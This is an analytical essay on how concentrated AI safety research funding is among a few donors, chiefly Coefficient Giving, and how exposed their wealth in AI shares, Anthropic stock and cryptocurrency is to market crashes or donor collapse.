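# How exposed AI safety research is to market crashes and the loss of its donors

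## The argument that a catastrophe would cut off funding for AI safety research

AI safety research is work to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Technical researchers look for ways to train AI systems that reliably pursue the aims their developers intended, to work out what goes on inside a neural network, and to test a new system for dangerous abilities before its release. Policy researchers study which laws, treaties or company rules would lower the danger. Some companies that do safety research also do capabilities research, which makes AI systems more capable, whatever its effect on their safety.

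Much AI safety research outside the AI companies depends on donations from a few very rich people, who hold a large part of their wealth in technology shares, stakes in AI companies and cryptocurrency. All of these can lose half their value in a year. They could fall further if a war or pandemic caused a deep depression, which might also slow AI development. The slowdown could help or hurt safety, depending partly on whether the donors could keep funding research.

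### Who does the research and who pays for it

The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time workers, some 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author estimated a total of 400 for 2022. The totals are rough because they rely on intuitive guesses made after looking at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published output.

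In the analysis's table of technical organisations, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together employ about 90 of these people. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, has 50, and university groups have roughly 130. More than 300 are at nonprofits and small companies, including METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models for dangerous behaviour. Readers of the analysis thought the company figures were too low, and the author accepted that they might miss people who work on safety only part of the time. Public bodies employ a larger share of the people working on policy, with 50 of the 500 at the European AI Office alone.

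These employers depend on donors to different degrees. AI companies pay their safety staff out of revenue and investors' money, and government institutes pay theirs out of taxes. Professors draw university salaries, but they usually need grants, some of them public, to pay for students and computing. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists a programme run by two US government agencies that offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work. Small companies can sell a product or raise venture capital. Most nonprofits have little to sell and would close without donations.

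These categories overlap. The British institute runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Still, donors' losses would mainly affect the nonprofits and, to a lesser extent, the university groups.

### How donations reach researchers

People with large fortunes have traditionally given through private foundations. *EO operational requirements*, guidance from the IRS, the US tax authority, describes a private foundation as a charity that a family or small group typically controls and that draws much of its support from a few sources and from investment income. A public charity gets more of its money from the general public or from government. The IRS says that most foundations mainly make grants to other charities. A foundation pays these grants from its endowment, or invested assets, and its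 payout rate is the share of those assets it spends in a year. A foundation with $1 billion and a payout rate of 5% gives away $50 million a year. If its endowment halves and the rate stays the same, it gives away $25 million.

The most important foundation here is Good Ventures, which Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. Its partner organisation, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), researches and recommends grants, which are funded mainly with the couple's money, and is the largest funder of AI safety research. It directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

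A donor-advised fund is simpler to set up than a foundation. It is an account at a public charity. The donor makes an irrevocable gift to the charity, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends where the money should go. Until then, the account's investments can fall in value, as a foundation's can.

Some money also passes through regrantors, people who each receive a budget from a donor and decide alone which projects to support. Manifund runs a platform on which regrantors do this in public, sometimes within days. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away the money of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, of Moskovitz, has a similar scheme in which around 40 people each hold roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for fast grants. Some organisations both receive and make grants. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to the field, had made 1,276 mostly small grants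 worth $9.15 million by November 2026, and had received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving the year before. An applicant may therefore see a dozen places to ask for money, several of which draw on the same fortune.

Donors can lose their money in two ways. In a market crash, as in 2008, asset prices fall sharply, and donors become poorer but can still give. They can cut grants, or keep grants level and run down the endowment. In a donor collapse, a donor suddenly becomes unable to give because of fraud, bankruptcy or total loss. The failure of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 took away one of the field's big donors in about a week.

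### The six premises

The argument that a catastrophe would leave AI safety research worse off runs as follows.

1. The research depends on few donors, so one donor's decision or misfortune can move the budget of the whole field.
2. The donors' assets fall together. Technology shares, stakes in AI companies and cryptocurrency tend to lose value in the same months, and a second donor is then in no position to make up for the first.
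3. Grants fall when wealth falls. The link is easiest to see in good years: the charity evaluator GiveWell reported that Coefficient Giving had renewed its support, with $175 million for 2026, partly because Good Ventures had more assets available and wanted to spend them faster.
4. When a donor fails, others do not fill the gap in time. The limit is a nonprofit's runway, the time it can keep operating if no new money arrives. A funder who steps in after a year is no use to an organisation with a runway of six months.
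5. A catastrophe large enough to slow AI would bring a deeper and longer fall in wealth than recent crises did. Markets recovered from 2008 and from 2022 within a few years. A great war might close them or destroy the companies whose shares the donors own.
6. AI development would lose less. AI companies have customers and very large investors, and governments may come to treat the technology as a weapon they cannot do without.

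If all six hold, a catastrophe would slow AI progress but reduce safety research even more.

No published work appears to make the full argument that a war or pandemic would cause AI safety research to lose its donors. The six premises are a reconstruction. Parts of the argument have been in print for years, and the most developed part is about the stock market.

### Todd's warning about a crash in AI shares

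Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, asked in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* (2024) what a fall in AI share prices would do to people who work on safety. He was writing for readers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and supplies many of the field's donors and staff.

In the first half of the post, Todd argues that a crash is quite likely. Shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had lost more than half their value in 2018 and again in 2022. Option prices at the time of writing implied yearly swings of about 60%, which Todd used to estimate a 15% or so chance that the shares would halve within a year. Spending on chips was already based on the assumption that revenue from AI software would reach hundreds of billions of dollars within a couple of years. If that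 revenue failed to double in some year, investors might sell, even while the technology kept improving. A recession, higher interest rates or a geopolitical shock could each be enough to trigger a crash too. Todd was not pessimistic about the technology. About half of Todd's own share portfolio was in AI companies, which Todd thought the market still underpriced.

Todd noted that Good Ventures seemed to hold an old investment in Meta and that other donors had stakes in Anthropic. Some donors hold AI shares deliberately as mission hedging, which means owning assets that gain value when the problem gets worse. An AI crash would probably come when other shares and cryptocurrency were falling too, so donors' capital might halve. Funding would tighten, though probably by less than it had in 2023, after FTX collapsed. Public opinion might also turn. People who had warned loudly about AI would look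 like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and new policy would be harder to pass for some years. Todd also expected the effects to reinforce one another, with cancelled projects hurting morale, low morale causing quarrels, and quarrels attracting hostile press coverage that lowered morale further.

This states the second and third premises well and adds a non-financial mechanism. But Todd did not conclude that a crash would leave safety worse off overall. A crash would also reduce investment in AI and delay the most powerful systems, perhaps by a couple of years if share prices halved, and Todd counted that delay as partial compensation. Todd's argument lacks the sixth premise, which is the one that makes the catastrophe argument so gloomy.

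Not everyone accepts that a catastrophe would cut off funding. Bouchard (2025), in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, predicted a financial collapse far larger than FTX's but said flatly that it would not make funding dry up. Bouchard gave no reason, and was more interested in whether effective altruists would rethink their belief that human-level AI was near. Bouchard's low view of AI's prospects has held up poorly, but the prediction about funding does not depend on it. Critics of the AI companies may even see a crash as an opportunity. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* proposes funding a movement outside AI safety, arguing that safety researchers and their funders have worked too closely with the companies to take advantage of a crash.

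### An older dispute about slow growth

The catastrophe side of the argument goes back to *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (Yudkowsky 2013). Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, argued there that a poorer world would probably handle AI better. He reasoned that safety research depends on long chains of insight in which each step needs the one before, so extra people cannot speed it up much. Builders of unsafe AI can divide their work among many teams and make up for poor understanding with computing power. Slow growth therefore hinders the builders more and gives safety researchers extra years to think.

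A reply, *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, argued instead that growth should help safety research if that research consists of long chains of thought. In a richer economy, better tools and services save time, so each researcher gets more done in a working life. One person can then carry a chain of thought further before someone new has to start over.

Neither side said much about who would pay the researchers, but some of Yudkowsky's readers did in comments under the post. One asked whether nonprofits do disproportionately badly in recessions. Another expected people in a downturn to take more technological risks and to be less willing to listen to or fund those who urge caution. A third pointed out that a cold war could slow the economy and still speed up research with military uses.

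That last point is central to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013). The essay argues that pandemics, financial collapse and similar disasters make war more likely, and that war brings public money, a greater willingness to take risks and hostility between states, all of which speed up a race to build AI. Its example is the Manhattan Project, which employed over 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. The essay acknowledges that a catastrophe might instead reduce output and give people more time for reflection, and concludes that the net effect is very unclear. Neither the essay nor a comment by Gardiner on the Effective Altruism Forum discusses how safety research would be funded. Gardiner's concern is that much of the movement, which lived around Oxford close to two likely nuclear targets, might be killed.

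### Which premises carry the most weight

One of Yudkowsky's commenters made a remark that can be put as a small calculation. What matters, the commenter said, is whether enough safety work gets done before enough AI work does, so a slowdown that hits both equally only postpones the result. Suppose dangerous AI arrives once capabilities researchers have done a total amount of work *K*. If they do *C* of it each year, the time left is *K*/*C*. Safety researchers who do *S* a year will have done *S* × *K*/*C* by then. Now let a catastrophe cut safety work by a fraction *s* and capabilities work by a fraction *c*, for the whole of the remaining period. The total amount of safety work changes by the factor

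(1 − *s*) / (1 − *c*).

If safety work falls by half and capabilities work by 30%, the factor is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and the world reaches dangerous AI with 29% less safety work behind it. If capabilities work falls by 70% instead, the factor is about 1.67. Safety researchers have lost half their budget in both cases, and in the second they still get two-thirds more done before the deadline. (Yudkowsky would add that some thinking takes years whatever the budget, which makes delay worth more than the formula allows.)

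So the argument depends most on the sixth premise, that *s* is larger than *c*. Without it, the other five imply only that safety researchers would have a hard time.

The third premise matters for market crashes because a foundation that loses half its endowment can double its payout rate and keep every grant going for some years. If the main donors would do that, a crash might not reduce researchers' funding at all. A bankrupt donor can't raise its payout rate, so in the case of a donor collapse the argument depends on the first and fourth premises instead. Either a market crash or a donor collapse could therefore produce a large *s*, and a critic has to rebut both cases.

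The fifth premise is the hardest to judge, because nobody has seen a modern AI industry, or its donors, go through a major war. It is also in tension with the sixth. A more destructive catastrophe is more likely to ruin the donors, but it would also harm chip factories, power supplies and the AI companies' own investors.

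## How few funders the research depends on

The argument's first premise is about funder concentration, the degree to which a field's money comes from one or a few sources. The number of funders is a poor measure of it. Manifund tracks more than 800 funders of AI safety work, but the field could still depend on one of them if that one provides enough of the money.

### What each funder gives

The amounts below are Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars. Each percentage is a funder's share of the column total, and a dash means Manifund had no figure.

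| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Share | Expected 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker for Moskovitz, Tuna and some other donors | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to very rich donors, with some funds of its own | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also makes investments | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
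| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund for work in Europe and Asia | – | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several donors | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent grants | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% |
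| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | 0 | 0% | 11 | 1% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Grant programme of the German investor Jan Beckers | – | – | 10 | 1% |
| Manifund | Public platform for donors and regrantors | 6 | 1% | 8 | <1% |
| Transformative AI Fund | Small grants; successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1 | <1% | 4 | <1% |
| **Total** | | **566** | | **1,852** | |

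In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave nearly seven times as much as Longview, the next largest funder, and 2.6 times as much as all the other funders combined. If the 2026 expectations hold, it will still give somewhat more than the others combined.

### How rough the figures are

Manifund calculated the 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving by adding the grants on two public lists, $324.3 million from its fund for AI and $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Some of the $85 million may have funded work on risks other than AI. But the lists also omit some grants, including Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever ($160 million to a new research organisation called Resolution) and a grant of more than $70 million to the technical lab Redwood Research.

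Coefficient Giving's own totals suggest that the public lists understate the funding. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). In August 2026 it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025.

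These are commitments, and some cover several years. One is a $68 million grant over three years to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data on AI progress. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, almost exactly a third of that sum, so the money probably arrives in yearly instalments. If so, two thirds of the grant has not yet been paid, and the donor can pay it only if it stays solvent.

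Several of the other 2026 figures are little more than guesses. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising over $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which also covers biological and cyber defence and AI's effect on young people. By November it had not published a list of the grants. An earlier edition of Manifund's bulletin put Longview's figure at about $350 million by doubling the half-year rise in its reported lifetime giving, from $89 million to $266 million. The current figure of $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million across all its causes, including animal welfare. Astralis spoke of mobilising about $100 million in 2026 and set a goal of $100 million in actual grants for 2027, so part of its 2026 figure may be money raised but not yet given.

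The Tactical Opportunities Fund publishes no yearly totals. Its 2025 figure comes from Manifund's *Trace*, a grants database whose makers call their totals for such funders best guesses and warn that AI assigned most of the cause labels. Even when a funder publishes everything, its grants may need to be sorted by cause. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports several causes, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which classified the fund's 89 grantees by looking at their websites, put AI's share at about 86%. Counting only that share would reduce the fund's 2025 figure from $35 million to $30 million.

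Some money appears in the table twice. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, the Tactical Opportunities Fund sent $2.8 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons before it closed. Removing BlueDot and Manifund from the 2026 column would raise Coefficient Giving's share by only about half a percentage point. The guesses affect that share much more. If Coefficient Giving reaches its billion and every other funder gives only half of what Manifund expects, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 is 70%, about what it was in 2025.

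### Measuring the concentration

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, takes every funder into account. It is the sum of the squared shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

*H* is 1 with a single funder and 1/*n* with *n* funders of equal size. So 1/*H* is the number of equal-sized funders that would give the same concentration.

For 2025, Coefficient Giving adds 0.72², or 0.52, to *H*, and all the other funders together add only 0.02. This makes *H* 0.54 and 1/*H* 1.8. For 2026, *H* is 0.33 and 1/*H* is 3.0. By this measure, the field went from the equivalent of slightly under two equal funders to three in one year.

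Most of that improvement comes from funders with no 2025 figure in the table. Among the eight funders with figures for both years, Coefficient Giving's share falls only from 72% to 70%. The rest of the drop comes from the other five. Astralis was already making grants before 2026, so its missing 2025 figure makes the change look larger than it was. Lightcone Commons and BlueDot partly pass on money from existing donors, and the GTR fund is small. The OpenAI Foundation is therefore the most important newcomer. Without it, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 is 62% and *H* is 0.42. So a large part of the field's diversification comes from one foundation that has not yet published its grants and whose wealth is a stake in an AI company.

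Manifund's author similarly noticed, when compiling the first edition, that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been around for a long time. AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors.

Older totals suggest that funding was already this concentrated in 2024. Stephen McAleese counted $111.2 million in AI safety grants that year, of which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $63.6 million, or 57%. His total includes about $23 million from a US science agency, OpenAI and a joint fund of the AI companies. Without that money, Open Philanthropy's share is 72%, the same as in 2025, and *H* is 0.55. The match is partly luck, because McAleese defined the field more narrowly than Coefficient Giving does.

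The gap between the largest funder and the next one widened. McAleese estimated that in 2023 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, granted about $46 million for AI safety and the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million. By the two organisations' own figures, the ratio between them was about four to one in 2024 and ten to one in 2025, because Coefficient Giving doubled its giving while the Survival and Flourishing Fund stayed between $33 million and $41 million a year. The FTX Future Fund, which gave around $32 million to AI safety within about six months of 2022, no longer existed in any of these years.

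### Funds and the donors behind them

A table of funders can make the field look more diverse than it is, because one person's money may be behind several rows. The Survival and Flourishing Fund ran its main 2025 round for Tallinn alone, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). In 2026 Moskovitz paid $29 million of the fund's $63 million. Oliver Habryka announced a new grant process in *Lightcone Commons* in July 2026. The first funders listed were Tallinn, with $10 million if others put in as much, and Moskovitz, with about $5 million. An applicant whom Coefficient Giving turns down can now apply to two other places, but some of their money also comes from Moskovitz.

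One row may also contain many donors. Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, about a fifth of its giving across all causes. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. Small donors provide a minor share of the funding, and they are losing one of their main ways to give because Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, for which *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* sought contributions.

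Moskovitz and Tuna themselves would account for 56% of the field's money in 2026 if all of Coefficient Giving's AI money were theirs, counting Moskovitz's gifts through the two other funds. If a fifth of Coefficient Giving's AI money came from other people, the same fraction as across all its causes, their share would be 45%. The same assumptions give 72% and 58% for 2025.

Whether to count donors or the organizations that direct their money depends on what goes wrong. In a market crash the donors matter, and having another donor makes the funding safer unless both fortunes consist of the same shares. If Coefficient Giving had a scandal or changed its mind, all the money it directs would be in doubt, whoever had supplied it. Coefficient Giving has sped up its grantmaking, and a typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved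 $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. This helps researchers who need money quickly, but it also means that very few people have to change their minds for a grantee to lose its funding.

### Whether grantees could replace their main funder

Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, considers a grantee's funding too concentrated if no other funder could become its majority funder should the main one withdraw. He thinks the number and size of funders are not enough to judge this on their own. He believes many grantees of Coefficient Giving would fail his test, and recalls strategy meetings in which people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. Lewars also runs a fund and wants donors to build up more large grantmakers, an interest he declares. Only a few organisations publish enough information to apply the test.

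*Financial Transparency*, which lists every gift to MATS, a program that trains new safety researchers, shows $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025. Of this, $11.8 million came from Coefficient Giving through one charity that manages donor-advised funds, $3.6 million from Coefficient Giving through another, and $4.6 million from Good Ventures. These three entries come from the same funder and make up 96% of the total. The next largest donor gave $450,000. In 2024, Coefficient Giving gave roughly $4 million of the about $6.2 million MATS raised, so MATS tripled its income by relying more heavily on this one funder.

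A new majority funder for MATS would have had to provide a little over $10 million. In 2025 that was 17% of Longview's AI giving and 30% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total giving. Either funder would have had to drop many other grantees to cover it. With the larger budgets expected in 2026, it would be about 5% of Longview's giving or 4% of the OpenAI Foundation's. MATS therefore effectively failed the test in 2025, but it might pass now if Longview or the OpenAI Foundation wanted to take it on and decided in time.

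Epoch AI is in a similar position. Of the gifts over $70,000 that Epoch lists, Coefficient Giving supplied about 86% by value in 2025 and 98% in the first ten months of 2026. The only other donor listed for 2026 is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $646,000. A replacement for Coefficient Giving would have to provide more than $11 million a year. Unlike MATS, Epoch has paying clients, including AI companies, investors and government bodies, but it doesn't publish how much they pay. It also keeps part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI shares, so its reserves might shrink in the same months as its main donor's wealth.

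METR is a well-known organisation that does without the largest funder. It thanks about twenty supporters by name, and Coefficient Giving is not among them. The list includes the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED, the conference organisation), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, old American foundations such as Pew and Packard, and the British AI Security Institute. METR takes no money from AI companies or from donors who work at the leading ones, although it uses free computing from the companies. It probably passes Lewars's test, but it gives no amounts, so one supporter could still be paying for most of its work.

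The newest and largest grantees almost certainly depend on very few funders. The $160 million for Resolution is slightly more than all the other funders in the table combined gave to the field in 2025.

Lewars's test covers a funder leaving one grantee, which is the right case when the funder has changed its opinion of that grantee. In that case, Longview alone might be able to rescue MATS. But if the donor's wealth disappeared, MATS, Epoch, Redwood, Resolution and many others would need a new majority funder in the same month and would compete for the same few budgets. The remaining funders together could not rescue them all. To keep the field's total giving level without Coefficient Giving, the other funders would have had to multiply their grants by 3.6 in 2025. On the 2026 expectations, they would have to multiply them by only 2.2, but the gap in dollars has grown from about $400 million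 to $1 billion.

### Research that companies and governments pay for

Some safety research doesn't depend on donors. About 17% of the people in the 2025 count of the field worked at the big AI companies, the AI Security Institute or the European AI Office. The true share is probably higher, because the count may miss some company staff.

The cost of this work is harder to estimate, because companies do not publish safety budgets. McAleese's rule of thumb is that a researcher costs an employer about twice their gross salary. If company researchers earn $250,000 to $500,000 a year, which may be low for 2026, the 90 in the count cost $45 million to $90 million a year, or up to $270 million if there are really three times as many. At half that pay, the 100 people at the two public bodies add $25 million to $50 million. A reasonable range for company and government work is therefore $70 million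 to $320 million a year, excluding the cost of large experiments. The funders in the table gave another $566 million. By this estimate, donors provided 64% to 89% of the total for 2025, and Coefficient Giving alone provided 46% to 64%.

Companies and governments also give money or equipment to outside researchers, mostly in smaller amounts. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint fund of over $10 million with philanthropic partners in late 2023. Manifund has found no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down. Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, has promised $5 million. The big exception is Nvidia, which in October 2026 committed computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. At $50 million a year, Nvidia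 would rank among the larger funders in the table, but computing time cannot pay salaries or keep a nonprofit open.

Counting universities could change the estimate of how much the field depends on a few funders more than counting any of these, depending on what qualifies as safety research. McAleese cites a rough estimate that academics contribute about as much to AI safety as effective altruists do, if related work on topics such as robustness and transparency is included but heavily discounted. If academic work was worth as much as all the donations in 2025, Coefficient Giving paid for only about 30% of the total. Most of those academics would carry on if Coefficient Giving disappeared, but they work on reliability in general. The nonprofits that study catastrophic risk would have to find another funder.

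## What the donors' wealth is held in

A second large donor protects the field from a market crash only if the two donors' fortunes do not shrink together. The argument's second premise is that both would fall at once. Testing that premise requires knowing what the donors own, how closely the values of those assets move together, and how easily the donors can sell them.

A donor's exposure to an asset is the amount by which the donor's wealth changes when the asset's price does. Someone with 40% of their wealth in Meta shares loses 20% of it if Meta halves. If *w* is an asset's share of the portfolio and *f* is the fraction by which its price falls, the loss on the whole portfolio is

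*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Correlation measures how closely two prices move together. It runs from −1 (always in opposite directions) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (always in step). Take two equally rich donors whose fortunes each swing by about 60% in a typical year, which was Todd's figure for Nvidia. If *ρ* is the correlation between the fortunes, their combined wealth swings by

60% × √((1 + *ρ*) / 2)

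The combined swing is 42% with a correlation of 0 and 57% with a correlation of 0.8, so at 0.8 the second donor hardly makes the total steadier.

An asset is liquid if its owner can easily turn it into cash without pushing its price down. Government bonds are very liquid. Shares in a private company may be almost impossible to sell for years, so a donor who owns little else can run short of money for grants while still being rich on paper.

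### What the main donors own

Moskovitz's fortune began with shares in Facebook, now Meta. He later co-founded the software company Asana and has long been its largest shareholder. US rules make directors and very large shareholders of a listed company report their holdings, so outsiders can follow the Asana stake. There is no public record of how much Meta stock Moskovitz and Tuna have kept. Good Ventures files a yearly tax return listing its investments, but the return appears long after the year it covers. The couple publish no overall account of what they own.

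Moskovitz and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times report on their stake, which is worth billions of dollars. They transferred it to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from a sale. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so it is unclear whether the money is available for AI safety grants. "Billions" is also too vague to show how much of the couple's giving depends on Anthropic.

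Tallinn has invested in cryptocurrency and AI companies. In May 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Macroscopic (then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research) also invested. Money behind four of the funders in Manifund's table therefore went into Anthropic in that round. Tallinn, Schmidt and Macroscopic don't publish how much of that investment they still hold or what share of their assets it makes up.

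Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is a 26% stake in OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, put the stake at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. That looks out of date, because AI Coachella Valley (2026) gives a valuation of $852 billion from a funding round in March 2026, which would make the stake worth roughly $220 billion. The $250 million that Manifund expects the Foundation to give to AI safety in 2026 is about 0.1% of this. Even if OpenAI lost 90% of its value, the Foundation could afford these grants by selling some of its shares, so its main financial risk is being unable to find a buyer.

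Longview and Astralis, which together account for 16% of the money expected in 2026, do not publish what their donors own. Those donors might hold property, bonds or Anthropic shares.

### Anthropic's share listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold them at $83 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued the company at $1.5 trillion at its debut. That figure fits the opening price of $111.50 better than the $83 listing price. The 13.4 billion shares counted in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) were worth $1.49 trillion at the opening price and $1.11 trillion at the listing price.

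Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) counted about 1.69 billion founders' shares, so the pledge covers about 1.35 billion. Its value rises and falls with the share price.

| Date | Share price | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Last private funding round | about $59 | $79 billion |
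| Listing price | $83 | $112 billion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $151 billion |
| Low in the week of 23 November | $73.85 | $100 billion |
| Close on 3 December | about $121 | $164 billion |

Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They fell below their $83 listing price on 24 November (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). They reached a low of $73.85 before starting to rebound (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*).

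By the morning of 4 December, Anthropic's share price had reached $124.17 and then fallen to $114.44, according to 钛媒体's Chinese-language market report *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. The report gives the drop from the previous close as 5.45%, so that close was about $121.

The value of the founders' pledge thus rose by $64 billion in less than two weeks, and it could fall by as much just as fast. The increase is more than a hundred times what all the funders in Manifund's table gave in 2025.

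### Pledges, gifts of shares and cash

In its filing for the listing, Anthropic describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, and leaves the timing and recipients open, according to Sataua. AI safety organisations therefore cannot plan their budgets around the $112 billion, since a founder may give later or give to something else. Pollard reports that at least one founder will soon donate to a savings programme for American children.

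A gift of shares is more secure because the donor cannot take it back, but the recipient still bears the risk that the price will fall. This applies to the Moskovitz and Tuna stake and to the shares that Anthropic employees have given to charity. About half the staff take part in the company's donation-matching programme, and Olson says that early hires could get a match of three dollars for each dollar they gave. An early employee who gave 1,000 shares on those terms would send 4,000 to charity, worth $332,000 at the listing price. The company matches in Class N shares, which have no vote but the same economic rights as ordinary shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The match therefore makes the gift larger but leaves all of it dependent on the value of Anthropic's shares.

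Anthropic estimates that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good" in all, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The founders' pledge covers about 10% of the shares outstanding and a new company fund will get 5%, which leaves about 5% for the staff programme of employees' gifts and the match. That is roughly $55 billion at the listing price, though the sum could be larger if Anthropic counts stock options among its shares.

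Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If it did so after the first such rise, the fund would hold 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much, so the fund's value would have grown 2.1-fold. The fund would therefore gain proportionally more from a boom than an ordinary shareholder would.

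The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the shares do not pass to an independent charity. Little of the money may reach safety researchers outside Anthropic. The company's main example of how the money could be used is helping workers whose jobs AI threatens, and it says it does its safety research in-house because that work also has commercial value. Some organisations, including METR, would refuse the money.

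Only cash is safe from a fall in the share price, and most of Anthropic's staff cannot get it yet. Pollard reports that many can neither sell nor give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Some sales are already possible. Employees and officers other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their restricted shares from the first trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). MarketWatch lists four more releases between 15 December and 2 February, bringing the total to about 1.6 billion shares held by various owners. Another 1.7 billion follow shortly after the company publishes its 2026 results.

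If AI shares crashed this winter, the new donors would take most of the loss before they could do anything about it. Even without a crash, many owners may want to sell on the same few dates. The investor Michael Kramer wrote in MarketWatch that he expects the extra supply to push the price down.

### Cryptocurrency

For several years up to 2024, Tallinn tied his giving to the price of a cryptocurrency. He promised to fund grants worth at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. In 2023 that price was about $1,190, so the minimum was $23.8 million, and he gave $44 million. A promise like this can pass the swings in a crypto fortune on to grantees, but Tallinn set the minimum low enough that he could exceed it in a bad year.

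The largest crypto gift in the field came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. In 2021 he gave Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke, to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and other extreme risks. The gift had a stated value of $665 million, more than all the funders in Manifund's table gave in 2025.

A value like this is the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price, but nobody can sell that many tokens at that price. In May 2021 Shiba Inu lost more than a third of its value in a day after Buterin gave another large holding to a Covid relief fund in India. It lost about three quarters of its value in 2022, so a charity that held its tokens through that year instead of selling them earlier would have lost most of the gift.

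Whether cryptocurrency falls together with AI shares seems to depend on the cause. Rising interest rates hurt both in 2022, but in early December 2026 they moved in opposite directions. Bitcoin fell by 13.65% in 24 hours, to below $52,000, amid worry that AI might break the cryptography that protects it. At about the same time, Anthropic's shares rose 8.3% to a record close, according to *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻. A donor like Tallinn, who has invested in both, has some protection against news of this kind, but would have much less in a recession, when investors tend to sell anything risky.

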